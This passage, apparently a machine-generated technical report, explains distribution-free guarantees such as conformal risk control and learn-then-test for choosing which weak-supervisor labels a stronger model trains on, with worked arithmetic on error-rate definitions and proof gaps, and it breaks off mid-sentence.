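# Distribution-free guarantees for choosing which weak-supervisor labels a stronger model should learn from

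## What would a guarantee on a weak supervisor's labels say?

Most machine-learning models learn from labelled examples, such as a question with its answer, a pair of replies marked to show which is better, or a piece of code marked as working or not. In weak-to-strong training, a model called the student learns from labels given by a weak supervisor, which is a person or smaller model less capable than the student. Some of these labels are wrong. Checking them all would cost too much, and for hard material it may be impossible. But a developer can pay for trustworthy checks on a small sample and use the results to decide which of the remaining labels the student should learn from.

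Statisticians have several procedures for choosing which labels the stronger model should learn from so that the share of wrong labels stays under a chosen limit, and they can prove that the limit holds without knowing how the errors arise. Most of these procedures come from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that attaches error bounds to the output of any predictive model. But "the share of wrong labels" can be defined in several ways, and the same set of labels can have an error rate of 0.8% under one definition and 5% under another. A limit may also hold on average over many uses of a procedure or in nearly every use.

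### The weak-to-strong setting

The setting comes from a concern in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers steer AI assistants largely through human ratings of their output, which works as long as people can tell good output from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI asked what happens when people cannot, for instance when a model writes a million lines of intricate code. They had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

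They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label fresh examples. They then fine-tuned the large model (trained it further) on those weak labels. Separately they fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

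where the ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the wrong labels cost it nothing. In an experiment on science questions by Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the weak supervisor scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%, which gives 13.2/28.7, or 46%.

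The headline result of 2023 was of the same size, with GPT-4 typically recovering about half the gap on language benchmarks when trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which reply a person would prefer, a step in training real assistants. Part of the shortfall came from imitation. Burns and colleagues found that in many cases students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have picked up some of the mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once.

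One can respond by changing how the student learns from bad labels, or by changing which labels it sees. The 2023 paper mainly tried the first, with a training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own answers. Later work treats the problem partly as one of data selection. Lang and colleagues argue that some weak labels harm the student, and they substitute the student's own answer wherever a classifier predicts that the student already knows it. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) go further and view weak-to-strong generalization "primarily as a data selection problem". *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) addresses the choice among several weak supervisors. As its title suggests, the accuracy of a set of labels is different from how much a given student gains from it, and a bound on the error rate covers only accuracy.

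### From weak labels to a training set

Suppose a small model answers 1,000 science questions and gets 700 right. Its 1,000 answers are the weak labels that make up the label pool. The developer does not know that 300 of these labels are wrong, or which ones.

Each label next receives a trust score, a number that estimates how likely the label is to be correct. Uzunoğlu and colleagues add that the score is usable only if it can be computed without the correct answer. It might be the supervisor's stated confidence, the agreement between two supervisors, or the output of a small network that takes the supervisor's internal activations as input.

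The developer then draws a further sample of questions from the same source, say 200, and pays an expert to answer them, which provides the reference labels. These 200 examples form the calibration set. Each has a weak label, a trust score and a record of whether the weak label matches the reference label. None of them can have been used to tune the trust score, because the score will look better on the examples it was tuned on than on others.

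A statistical procedure computes a threshold from the calibration set and a target level α, which is the error rate the developer will tolerate. In the example, 160 of the 1,000 labels score above the threshold. These are the accepted labels, and the student trains on them. Eight of them are wrong, but the developer does not know this. The developer can discard the other 840 labels or pass them to experts or to a stronger model.

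Ordinary filtering lacks the threshold step. Uzunoğlu and colleagues keep a set number of the highest-scoring labels, and the share of kept labels that were correct ranged from 98% on general-knowledge questions to 69% on one set of mathematics problems. They could calculate these shares because their benchmarks included answers. A developer with an unlabelled pool would not know whether the share was closer to 98% or 69%.

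### Why a confidence cut-off guarantees nothing

A weak supervisor's confidence can replace the calibration set if that confidence is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the labels given with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Accepting every label given with at least 90% confidence would then make the accepted labels at least 90% correct in the long run. But the way developers build models doesn't ensure calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the average confidence of LeNet, an early image-recognition network, closely matched its accuracy, while ResNet, a later and more accurate network, was substantially more confident than accurate.

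Language models are miscalibrated in less predictable ways. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Subtracting nine points from each stated confidence would not fix this, because the gap depends on difficulty. The models were underconfident on easy tests, but on the hardest version of a task that asks for a person's age at death, they stated 34.2% confidence when the true chance of success was 9.6%. The gap also differs between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated probabilities of 15 models on four-choice questions, and five models did worse than guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best, tended to be underconfident.

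Evidence from labelling itself is more discouraging. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examined language models that mark passages as relevant or irrelevant to a search. When the choice was yes or no, every model averaged over 95% confidence on both its wrong labels and its right ones. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, more than half of each model's wrong labels must have had confidence above 90% (own arithmetic), so a 90% cut-off would keep most of the errors.

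Scores this poor as probabilities can still be useful for ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and then attempt them. Across 87 problems, its mean forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%. Even so, a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Forecasting a future attempt differs from rating confidence in a finished label, but the result is relevant because setting a threshold depends mainly on the order of the scores.

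Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, treat a model's probabilities as a heuristic that may be arbitrarily bad, and correct for its faults with a calibration set of held-out examples. They mainly discuss prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that contain the right one with a stated probability. If the model's probabilities are uninformative, the guarantee still holds, but the lists become too long to be useful. For weak labels, uninformative scores would instead lead to a threshold so strict that few or no labels pass. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, report a benefit from calibration on a set of hard mathematics problems. With a target error rate of 5%, the labels their procedure accepted had an error rate of 4.72%,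 compared with 11.32% for a competing method.

### The vocabulary of the proofs

Guarantees of this kind are distribution-free, which means they hold whatever the distribution of the data. Errors may be rare or common, and they may be concentrated in organic chemistry or spread evenly over all subjects. This is possible because some facts about ranks don't depend on the distribution. For example, if 20 people with different incomes are put in random order, the chance that the last has the highest income is 1 in 20, however unequal the incomes are. By contrast, the rule that about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean relies on a bell curve. Distribution-free guarantees still require assumptions, such as the random order in the income example.

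They are also finite-sample, which means that they hold at the actual sample size, not only as the sample grows without limit. Suppose an expert checks 50 weak labels drawn at random and finds none wrong. A standard large-sample formula takes the observed error rate and adds a margin proportional to the standard deviation of the sample. Both are zero here, so the formula puts the upper limit on the true error rate at 0%, which is absurd. An exact calculation instead finds the highest true error rate at which 50 random labels would still have a 5% chance of all being correct. This gives a valid finite-sample limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/50}$, or 5.8% (own arithmetic).

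Two assumptions about sampling recur. One is that examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each comes from the same source and no draw affects another. Repeated rolls of one die are i.i.d., and so are labels that an auditor draws at random from a pool, putting each back before drawing the next.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. sampling. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Suppose one of three labels is wrong, and an expert checks them in random order without replacement. The wrong label is equally likely to turn up first, second or third, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because once the wrong label has turned up, the rest are certain to be right. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) lists i.i.d. draws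 and draws without replacement as two of many special cases of exchangeability. Exchangeability fails if the expert works through the easiest questions first and leaves the hard ones unchecked.

A p-value expresses how surprising an observation would be if some stated hypothesis, the null hypothesis, were true. Formally it is a number $p$ such that, under the null hypothesis, the probability that $p \le \tau$ is at most $\tau$, for every $\tau$ between 0 and 1. For weak labels a useful null hypothesis is "this label is wrong". Suppose the calibration set contains 19 wrong labels, and a new label has a higher trust score than all of them. If the new label is also wrong, and exchangeable with the 19, then with no ties it is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks. The chance that it comes out on top is 1 in 20, so its p-value is 0.05. In general,

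$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{wrong calibration labels scoring at least as high}\}}{1 + \#\{\text{wrong calibration labels}\}}$$

A p-value of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance that the label is wrong. Of the 300 wrong labels in the invented pool, about 15 would reach 0.05 or lower by luck. If only 30 correct labels also did, a third of the labels that passed this test would be wrong.

### Which error rate?

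In the invented pool, 160 of 1,000 labels pass the threshold, and 8 of the 160 are wrong. For each label, $A = 1$ if the procedure accepts it and $E = 1$ if it is wrong; each variable is 0 otherwise.

The joint error rate is the probability that a label is both accepted and wrong, $P(A=1, E=1)$. For a label picked at random from this pool it is 8/1,000, or 0.8%. The selected error rate is the probability that a label is wrong given that it was accepted:

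$$P(E=1 \mid A=1) = \frac{P(A=1, E=1)}{P(A=1)} = \frac{0.008}{0.16} = 5\%$$

The student sees only accepted labels, so the selected error rate describes its training data. A low joint rate is much easier to reach, because it also falls when the procedure accepts fewer labels. Accepting 160 labels at random from this pool would bring in about 48 wrong ones. The selected error rate would be 30%, the same as with no filter, but the joint rate would be 4.8%, which would meet a requirement that it stay under 5%.

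Both rates are probabilities for a single label. For a whole batch of $m$ labels the natural quantity is the false labelling proportion, the share of wrong labels among those accepted:

$$\text{FLP} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} A_j E_j}{\max\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m} A_j,\ 1\right)}$$

Here it is 8/160, again 5%. The maximum in the denominator makes the proportion 0 when the procedure accepts nothing. The proportion varies with the batch and the calibration set, and its expected value, $\text{FLR} = E[\text{FLP}]$, is the false labelling rate. Huang and colleagues bound this rate. In multiple hypothesis testing, statisticians call it the false discovery rate.

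One can also divide the expectations instead of taking the expectation of the ratio:

$$\text{marginal rate} = \frac{E\left[\sum_j A_j E_j\right]}{E\left[\sum_j A_j\right]}$$

*Conformal Alignment* (2024) points out that this is the risk measure used in selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer. If every label in the batch has the same chance of being accepted and the same chance of being both accepted and wrong, the marginal rate equals the selected error rate, averaged over the randomness in the threshold.

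The false labelling rate and the marginal rate can differ a good deal because the first weights all runs equally, while the second weights each run by the number of labels it accepts. Suppose a procedure accepts 160 labels in half of its runs and 40 in the other half, and 8 of the accepted labels are wrong in every run. The false labelling rate is the average of 5% and 20%, or 12.5%. The marginal rate is 16/200, or 8%.

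Suppose every label in the pool is wrong. The marginal rate is then 100% for any procedure that ever accepts a label, whatever the threshold. According to *Conformal Alignment*, this is why Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, who proposed the false discovery rate, preferred it to the marginal version. The false labelling rate can still be 5%, because it is an average over all runs, and runs that accept nothing count as zero. This happens if the procedure accepts nothing in 19 runs out of 20 and accepts something in the twentieth. The bound holds, but the developer in the twentieth run has a training set with no correct labels.

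Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, bound something else again, the error of a whole dataset. They keep cheap labels where the model's uncertainty is low and buy expert labels for the rest. If $\tilde{Y}_i$ is the label that example $i$ ends up with and $Y_i$ is the expert's label, their guarantee for categorical labels reads

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\tilde{Y}_i \neq Y_i\} \le \varepsilon \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta$$

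(They write α for the failure probability, which this report calls δ, and ε for the tolerated error.) In the invented pool, an expert would relabel the 840 rejected examples, leaving 8 errors in 1,000 labels, or 0.8%. That rate applies to a student that trains on all 1,000 labels. If the student trains only on the 160 accepted weak labels, the same 8 errors make the rate 5%, about six times higher.

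### On average, or with high probability?

The threshold depends on which examples happen to fall into the calibration set. Two developers with the same pool and the same procedure will therefore end up with different thresholds and different error rates. One kind of guarantee bounds the average over all the calibration sets they might have drawn. The basic guarantee of conformal prediction is of this kind: Angelopoulos and Bates describe it as averaged over the randomness in both the calibration examples and the new example. The other kind bounds how often the error rate goes over the target. If $R(\lambda)$ is the selected error rate at threshold $\lambda$, and $\hat\lambda$ is the threshold that the procedure picks, the two read

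$$E\big[R(\hat\lambda)\big] \le \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Suppose four developers in five get an error rate of 2.5% and the fifth gets 15%. The average is 5%, so a 5% guarantee on the average holds. A high-probability guarantee with the same 5% limit and δ at 10% fails, because one developer in five is over the limit. If instead nine developers in ten get 5% and the tenth gets 100%, the high-probability guarantee holds, but the average is 14.5%, so the guarantee on the average fails. An average of 5% leaves at most a 10% chance of an error rate of 50% or more (own arithmetic, by Markov's inequality). A high-probability bound doesn't limit how large the error rate can be in the δ share of cases where it fails.

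*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes Jung and colleagues' (2025) high-probability guarantee on the selected error rate for language models that judge which of several responses people would prefer. For each candidate threshold, their method counts the errors among the calibration examples whose confidence is at or above the threshold. It uses that count to compute an exact upper limit, at confidence level 1 − δ, on the true error rate above the threshold. These limits guide the choice of threshold.

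High-probability guarantees generally need stronger assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that exchangeability is enough for a bound on the average, but a high-probability bound also needs the calibration sample to come close to the true distribution, which i.i.d. sampling ensures and exchangeability alone does not. Suppose one of 20 labels is wrong, and an expert checks 19 of them at random while the developer accepts the last one unchecked. The accepted label is wrong with probability 1/20, so the average error rate is 5%. But in any one draw the error rate is either 0% or 100%. It therefore exceeds 5% in 1 of every 20 draws on average, and a guarantee that this happens at most once in 100 draws would be false. Candès and colleagues avoid assumptions about where the data came from by treating the dataset as fixed and drawing the examples for expert checks at random with replacement,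 which makes the draws i.i.d.

Even a high-probability bound on $R(\hat\lambda)$ limits only an underlying error rate, so the particular labels the student trains on can contain a higher proportion of errors. If the selected error rate is exactly 5% and errors are independent, a batch of 160 accepted labels contains 8 wrong ones on average, but the chance of 9 or more is about 41% (own arithmetic). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the proportion in a single run can also exceed the target under their own guarantee. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the realized proportion for every cut-off simultaneously, so a developer can compare several cut-offs before choosing one.

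All of these quantities are averages over accepted labels, so they don't describe any particular label or subject. The 8 wrong labels might all fall among 20 accepted questions on chemistry. Then 40% of the chemistry labels the student learns from would be wrong, while the overall error rate would still be 5%. For prediction sets, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when no single input has positive probability, any method that guarantees its error rate separately at every input, for every distribution, must return sets about as uninformative as ones that ignore the data. A separate guarantee for each of a few groups fixed in advance is feasible, because one can calibrate within each group, but this requires enough reference labels in every group.

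## Can conformal risk control bound the error rate among accepted labels?

Conformal risk control sets a threshold so that the expected loss on the next example stays at or below α. The developer chooses the loss, within limits. For weak labels, the method easily bounds the joint error rate (the share of all labels that are both accepted and wrong). Bounding the selected error rate (the share of accepted labels that are wrong) is harder because it violates one of the conditions in the proof, and the repairs published since late 2025 either add an error term or rest on a proof with a gap.

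### The rule and its proof

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction from prediction sets to any bounded loss that never increases as the threshold gets stricter. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration example $i$ at threshold $\lambda$, let $B$ be the largest value the loss can take, and let $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss over the $n$ calibration examples. The rule picks the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

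$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The left side is the average loss over $n+1$ examples, with the new example's loss set to the worst possible value, $B$. If no threshold satisfies the inequality, the rule uses the strictest one, $\lambda_{\max}$.

The theorem assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable. Each loss must be non-increasing in $\lambda$, at most $B$ everywhere and at most $\alpha$ at $\lambda_{\max}$. It must also be right-continuous, a technical condition which ensures that the smallest passing threshold itself passes. Then, writing $\mathbb{E}$ for expected value,

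$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \le \alpha$$

The proof compares $\hat\lambda$ with $\lambda'$, the smallest threshold at which the average of all $n+1$ losses is at most $\alpha$. The developer can't compute $\lambda'$ without seeing the new example's loss. But that loss is at most $B$, so any threshold that passes the test used to choose $\hat\lambda$ also keeps this average at or below $\alpha$, and therefore $\lambda' \le \hat\lambda$. Since losses never increase with $\lambda$, the new example's loss at $\hat\lambda$ is at most its loss at $\lambda'$.

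It remains to bound the expected new loss at $\lambda'$. This threshold depends on the collection of $n+1$ examples but not on their order. By exchangeability, each member of the collection is equally likely to be the new example. Given the collection, the expected new loss at $\lambda'$ is therefore the average of the $n+1$ losses there, which is at most $\alpha$ by the definition of $\lambda'$. Averaging over all possible collections finishes the proof.

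The rule is also not very conservative. If, in addition, the losses are i.i.d. and non-negative, and no two jump at the same threshold, the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$. The exception is when even the loosest threshold has a loss far below $\alpha$, in which case the expected loss is that lower figure. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that an image model misses. With 1,000 calibration images, the average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

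### A budget for wrong labels

For label selection, let $S_i$ be the trust score of label $i$ and let $E_i = 1$ if the label is wrong. The loss is 1 if the label is accepted and wrong, and 0 otherwise:

$$L_i(\lambda) = \mathbf{1}\{S_i > \lambda \text{ and } E_i = 1\}$$

The loss is always 0 for a correct label, and for a wrong label it is 1 until the threshold reaches the label's score and 0 from then on. It therefore never increases as the threshold rises, and it is 0 at a threshold that rejects every label. The theorem applies with $B = 1$, so the joint error rate, which is the probability that a label is both accepted and wrong, is at most $\alpha$ on average over calibration sets.

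With 999 calibration examples and α = 1% (the figures in this example are my own arithmetic), the rule requires $(k+1)/1000 \le 0.01$, where $k$ is the number of wrong calibration labels that score above the threshold, so $k$ can be at most 9. The developer therefore ranks the calibration labels by trust score and sets the threshold at the score of the tenth wrong label from the top. A new wrong label is accepted only if it ranks among the top ten wrong labels in the combined 1,000 examples. If there are always at least ten wrong labels and no ties, the chance of this is exactly 10 in 1,000, so the bound is as tight as it can be.

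The bound holds only on average, so a particular developer may do worse. If the examples are i.i.d., the joint error rate exceeds 1% for about 46% of the calibration sets the developer might draw, and exceeds 1.5% for about 7% of them.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) shows that its method reduces to this rule for this kind of loss. It recommends bounding the joint rate when total harm has a fixed limit. In a pool of 10,000 labels, α = 1% means that on average at most 100 wrong labels reach the student, whether the threshold accepts 5,000 labels or 200.

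To get a bound on the selected error rate, one divides by the acceptance rate:

$$P(E=1 \mid A=1) \le \frac{\alpha}{P(A=1)}$$

If the threshold accepts 16% of labels on average, the bound is 0.01/0.16, or 6.25%. If it accepts 2%, the bound is 50%. The acceptance rate is easy to estimate without reference labels because every label in the pool has a trust score.

A developer who wants 5% instead of 6.25% might lower α to 0.8%, since 0.008/0.16 is 5%. The threshold must then stop at the eighth wrong label instead of the tenth, which usually means accepting fewer labels. If the acceptance rate drops to 13%, the bound is back at 6.2%. The developer could keep adjusting α until the ratio reaches 5%, but that would mean choosing α from the calibration data, and the theorem requires an α fixed beforehand.

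The size of the calibration set limits how low α can be. Even when no wrong calibration label scores above the threshold, the left side of the rule equals $1/(n+1)$. If that exceeds α, no threshold passes and the rule accepts nothing. A 1% limit therefore requires at least 99 reference labels. With 50, the lowest feasible α is 1/51, or about 2%. At a 16% acceptance rate, that bounds the error rate among accepted labels only at about 12%.

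### Why the selected error rate does not fit

The selected error rate is a ratio of two expectations, while the theorem bounds a single one. A little algebra removes the fraction. As long as the threshold accepts anything at all,

$$P(E=1 \mid A=1) \le \alpha \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[A\,(E-\alpha)\big] \le 0$$

One could use $A(E-\alpha)$ as the loss and aim for an average of zero. With α at 5%, the loss is 0.95 for an accepted wrong label, −0.05 for an accepted correct label, and 0 for a rejected label, so 19 accepted correct labels offset one accepted wrong one.

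The credit makes the loss non-monotone. When the threshold rises past the score of a correct label, the label loses its credit, and its loss rises from −0.05 to 0. In the proof, $\lambda' \le \hat\lambda$ still holds, but the loss at the stricter threshold $\hat\lambda$ can now be larger than the loss at $\lambda'$.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without monotonicity the rule can fail almost completely. In their counterexample, a separate coin toss sets the loss of each example at each threshold to 0 or 1, except at the strictest threshold, where the loss is always 0. The other thresholds all have the same expected loss, but if there are enough of them, one will have a low loss on the calibration set by luck, and the rule will choose it. Suppose there are 20 calibration examples, the coin is fair, and α is 20%. With 10 thresholds, the expected loss is 0.6%. With 1,000 it is 36%, and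 as the number grows it approaches 50% (own arithmetic). If the coin is biased so that it nearly always comes up 1, the expected loss can get arbitrarily close to $B$.

Trust scores are a simpler case than this, because each label's loss changes only once, at the label's own score, but the theorem for monotone losses still doesn't cover them.

To make the theorem apply again, the 2022 paper replaces each loss with its monotone upper envelope, the highest value the loss takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, tried this on an object detector, with a loss that penalised both missed objects and long lists of detections. The unmodified rule produced lists of 5.1 detections on average, but the measured loss exceeded the target in about 48% of random splits. The envelope cut that share to about 2% but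 lengthened the lists to an average of 12.6 detections.

For the selected error rate, using the envelope makes the rule accept no labels (own derivation). The envelope of a correct label's loss is 0 at every threshold, because some stricter threshold always rejects the label and removes its negative loss. Wrong labels keep their full positive loss. No negative losses remain to offset the worst-case term $B$, so no threshold can pass.

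Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a milder version that takes the envelope of the average loss instead of each loss separately. They prove that it works as the number of calibration examples goes to infinity, but leave open whether a version with the usual allowance for the new example works at any finite number.

### Applying the rule anyway

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, use the credit-and-cost loss directly. LEC stands for linear expectation constraints, after the inequality $\mathbb{E}[A(E-\alpha)] \le 0$, which is linear in the two indicators. They look for the loosest threshold at which

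$$\frac{\text{accepted wrong calibration labels} + 1}{\text{accepted calibration labels}} \le \alpha$$

This is the original rule applied to $A(E-\alpha)$ with a target of 0 and $B = 1$ (own derivation). At α = 5%, it requires at least 20 accepted calibration labels if none is wrong, or at least 40 if one is. By their theorem, if the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, the selected error rate is at most α, averaged over calibration sets.

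The theorem is false as stated. The proof treats the new example as interchangeable with the calibration examples at the chosen threshold. But the rule picked that threshold because the calibration examples above it had few errors, and the new example had no part in the choice. The 2022 proof avoids this problem by first using $\lambda'$, which treats all $n+1$ examples alike. It then relies on monotonicity to get from $\lambda'$ to $\hat\lambda$, a step that isn't available here.

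A simple case shows the failure (own derivation). Suppose 10% of weak labels are wrong and the trust score is pure noise. Then every accepted label has a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever the threshold. With α at 5%, the rule should accept no labels, and it often accepts none. But with at least 20 calibration labels, there is a 12% chance that the 20 highest-scoring ones are all correct, and then the rule accepts labels. The selected error rate counts only accepted labels, so it is 10%, twice the target.

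The rule did much better in experiments with useful scores. Wang and colleagues tested eight language models on two sets of questions, using thousands of calibration examples and averaging the results over 500 random splits. The error rate among accepted answers stayed at or just below the target, for example 4.97% for one model with a 5% target. The rule also kept more correct answers than a method based on exact high-probability limits, for example 72% against 62% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some of that gain comes from targeting the average error rate instead of a high-probability bound. So the rule looks like a decent heuristic when the score ranks labels well and there are plenty of reference labels, but it doesn't give a guarantee to a developer who wants one because they're unsure of the score.

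The paper extends the rule to pairs of models, which would suit a developer with two weak supervisors. When the first model's answer fails its threshold, the question goes to the second. At a 5% target on commonsense questions, the rule accepted 20.3% of answers from a small Qwen model alone, and adding a Llama model raised the total to 33.9%. The proof for pairs has the same gap.

### A limit on every procedure

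The noise example rules out more than LEC. Suppose a procedure sets a threshold from a finite calibration set and accepts labels at least some of the time. If the trust scores stay the same but an independent random draw makes each label wrong with probability 10%, every calibration set that was possible before is still possible, though perhaps rare. The procedure therefore still accepts labels some of the time, and each label it accepts has a 10% chance of being wrong. The same argument works for any fixed target α below 100%, so no procedure that ever accepts a label can keep the selected error rate, averaged over calibration sets, at or below α for every distribution (own argument).

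Bai and Jin make the weaker claim that this kind of criterion can be hard to control with finite samples and no model of the data. The guarantee has to be relaxed in some way. It can include an extra error term, as in the two repairs below, allow the bound to fail with probability δ, as learn-then-test does, or instead bound the false labelling rate, which counts a run that accepts nothing as having no errors.

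### Repairs with an extra error term

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces the monotonicity assumption with a stability condition, which compares two average losses over the same $n+1$ examples. For the first, each example is left out in turn, and its loss is measured at the threshold the procedure sets on the other $n$. For the second, a reference procedure sets one threshold on all $n+1$ examples. The procedure is β-stable if the first average exceeds the second by at most β in expectation. If the examples are exchangeable, the procedure ignores their order, and the reference procedure keeps the expected loss at α, then the expected loss on a new example is at most α + β. For monotone losses, the original rule has β = 0, which recovers the 2022 theorem.

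For the selected error rate, Angelopoulos adds α to the credit-and-cost loss so that it lies between 0 and 1, and picks the smallest threshold with an average loss of at most α. He bounds β in terms of $K$, the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one example is removed:

$$\beta \le \frac{2\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha\}\;\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

$K$ is small when the trust score ranks labels well, but it can be large when the running error rate stays just above α for a long stretch of the ranking, because a single label can then determine where the threshold falls.

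A bound of α + β on this loss is not yet a bound of α + β on the selected error rate. Undoing the algebra gives

$$P(E=1 \mid A=1) \le \alpha + \frac{\beta}{P(A=1)}$$

The bound adds an extra term to the target error rate, equal to β divided by the acceptance rate. This is my own derivation; the corollary printed in the paper omits the division. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006 with 1,000 calibration examples and concluded that the rule needed essentially no correction. Its accuracy was slightly below the 90% target. But if a weak supervisor's labels had the same β and an acceptance rate of 16%, the extra term would be 3.75 percentage points, so a 5% target would guarantee only that the error rate is at most 8.75%.

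The theorem takes β as known, but Angelopoulos estimates it by the bootstrap, drawing new datasets at random from the calibration set and repeating the calculation on each. He notes that nobody has yet proved this estimate valid in this setting, so a guarantee that uses it is weaker than the theorem's.

Aldirawi and colleagues give an error term that needs no estimating. They assume i.i.d. examples, not merely exchangeable ones, and a list of $m$ candidate thresholds fixed in advance. The loss must lie between 0 and $B$, and at the strictest threshold its expected value must be at most α. Under these conditions the original rule keeps the expected loss at or below $\alpha + D$, where

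$$D = B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{B}{2\sqrt{2n\log(2m)}}$$

The term grows slowly with the number of thresholds and shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration examples. It reflects how far the luckiest of the $m$ thresholds can stray from its true loss, which was the problem in the coin-toss example. For the selected error rate, $D$ too must be divided by the acceptance rate. With 100 thresholds and a 16% acceptance rate, the figures are these:

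| Reference labels | $D$ | Added to the selected error bound (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0563 | 35 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.0178 | 11 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 0.0056 | 3.5 percentage points |

Even with 100,000 reference labels, the guarantee for a 5% target is only 8.5%. For general losses the rule can't do much better, since Aldirawi and colleagues construct cases in which the excess over the target is of order $\sqrt{\log m / n}$. But their cases use arbitrary 0-or-1 losses. Losses built from a trust score are more regular, so the true excess in label selection may be far smaller.

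The theorem allows the developer to compensate by lowering the target to α − $D$ only if the strictest threshold has an expected loss of at most α − $D$. A threshold that rejects everything fails this condition, because the shifted loss counts each rejected label as exactly α. The developer would have to know another safe threshold in advance, which is what the rule was meant to find.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, bound the error rate among accepted labels with high probability. The bound holds for i.i.d. data and an acceptance rate above a chosen minimum, and their method can report that no threshold qualifies.

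### What the method certifies for weak labels

Conformal risk control bounds the share of the whole pool that is both accepted and wrong, not the error rate among accepted labels. If the calibration examples are exchangeable with the rest of the pool, this share is at most α on average over calibration sets. Dividing α by the average acceptance rate gives a valid bound on the error rate among accepted labels, but that bound cannot be fixed in advance and becomes loose when the threshold accepts few labels.

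A developer who has experts relabel every rejected example and trains the student on the whole pool only needs to bound the joint rate, which the 2022 theorem does with no extra term. If the student trains only on accepted weak labels, the developer needs one of the other guarantees.

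## How does learn-then-test choose a threshold, and how many checked labels does it need?

Learn-then-test starts from a list of candidate thresholds and keeps each one for which the calibration set gives strong enough evidence that the selected error rate is at most α. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, every threshold it keeps meets that limit. Allowing this chance of failure lets the method bound the selected error rate directly, with no extra error term. But it requires i.i.d. examples, while conformal risk control needs only exchangeable ones.

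Learn-then-test also needs enough checked labels above the threshold. With a 5% target error rate and δ at 10%, it needs at least 45, and 45 is enough only if all of them are correct. The hypothetical developer in the first section checked 200 labels, and a threshold that accepts 16% would keep about 32 of them. Even if all 32 were correct, the lowest error rate the developer could certify is 6.9% (own arithmetic).

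### One hypothesis for each threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, set out the method for any measure of error, whether or not it falls steadily as the threshold rises. The developer first lists the candidate thresholds $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$. Each gets a null hypothesis, which is that the threshold is unsafe:

$$H_j:\ R(\lambda_j) > \alpha$$

where $R(\lambda_j)$ is the selected error rate at $\lambda_j$. The null hypothesis here concerns a threshold, not a single label as in the earlier example of a p-value. The developer then computes a p-value for each hypothesis from the calibration set. A small p-value means that the accepted calibration labels contain fewer errors than an unsafe threshold would be likely to produce. Finally, a multiple-testing rule decides which p-values are small enough, and the thresholds that pass are certified.

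The rule has to keep the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of certifying even one unsafe threshold, at or below δ. If it does, then

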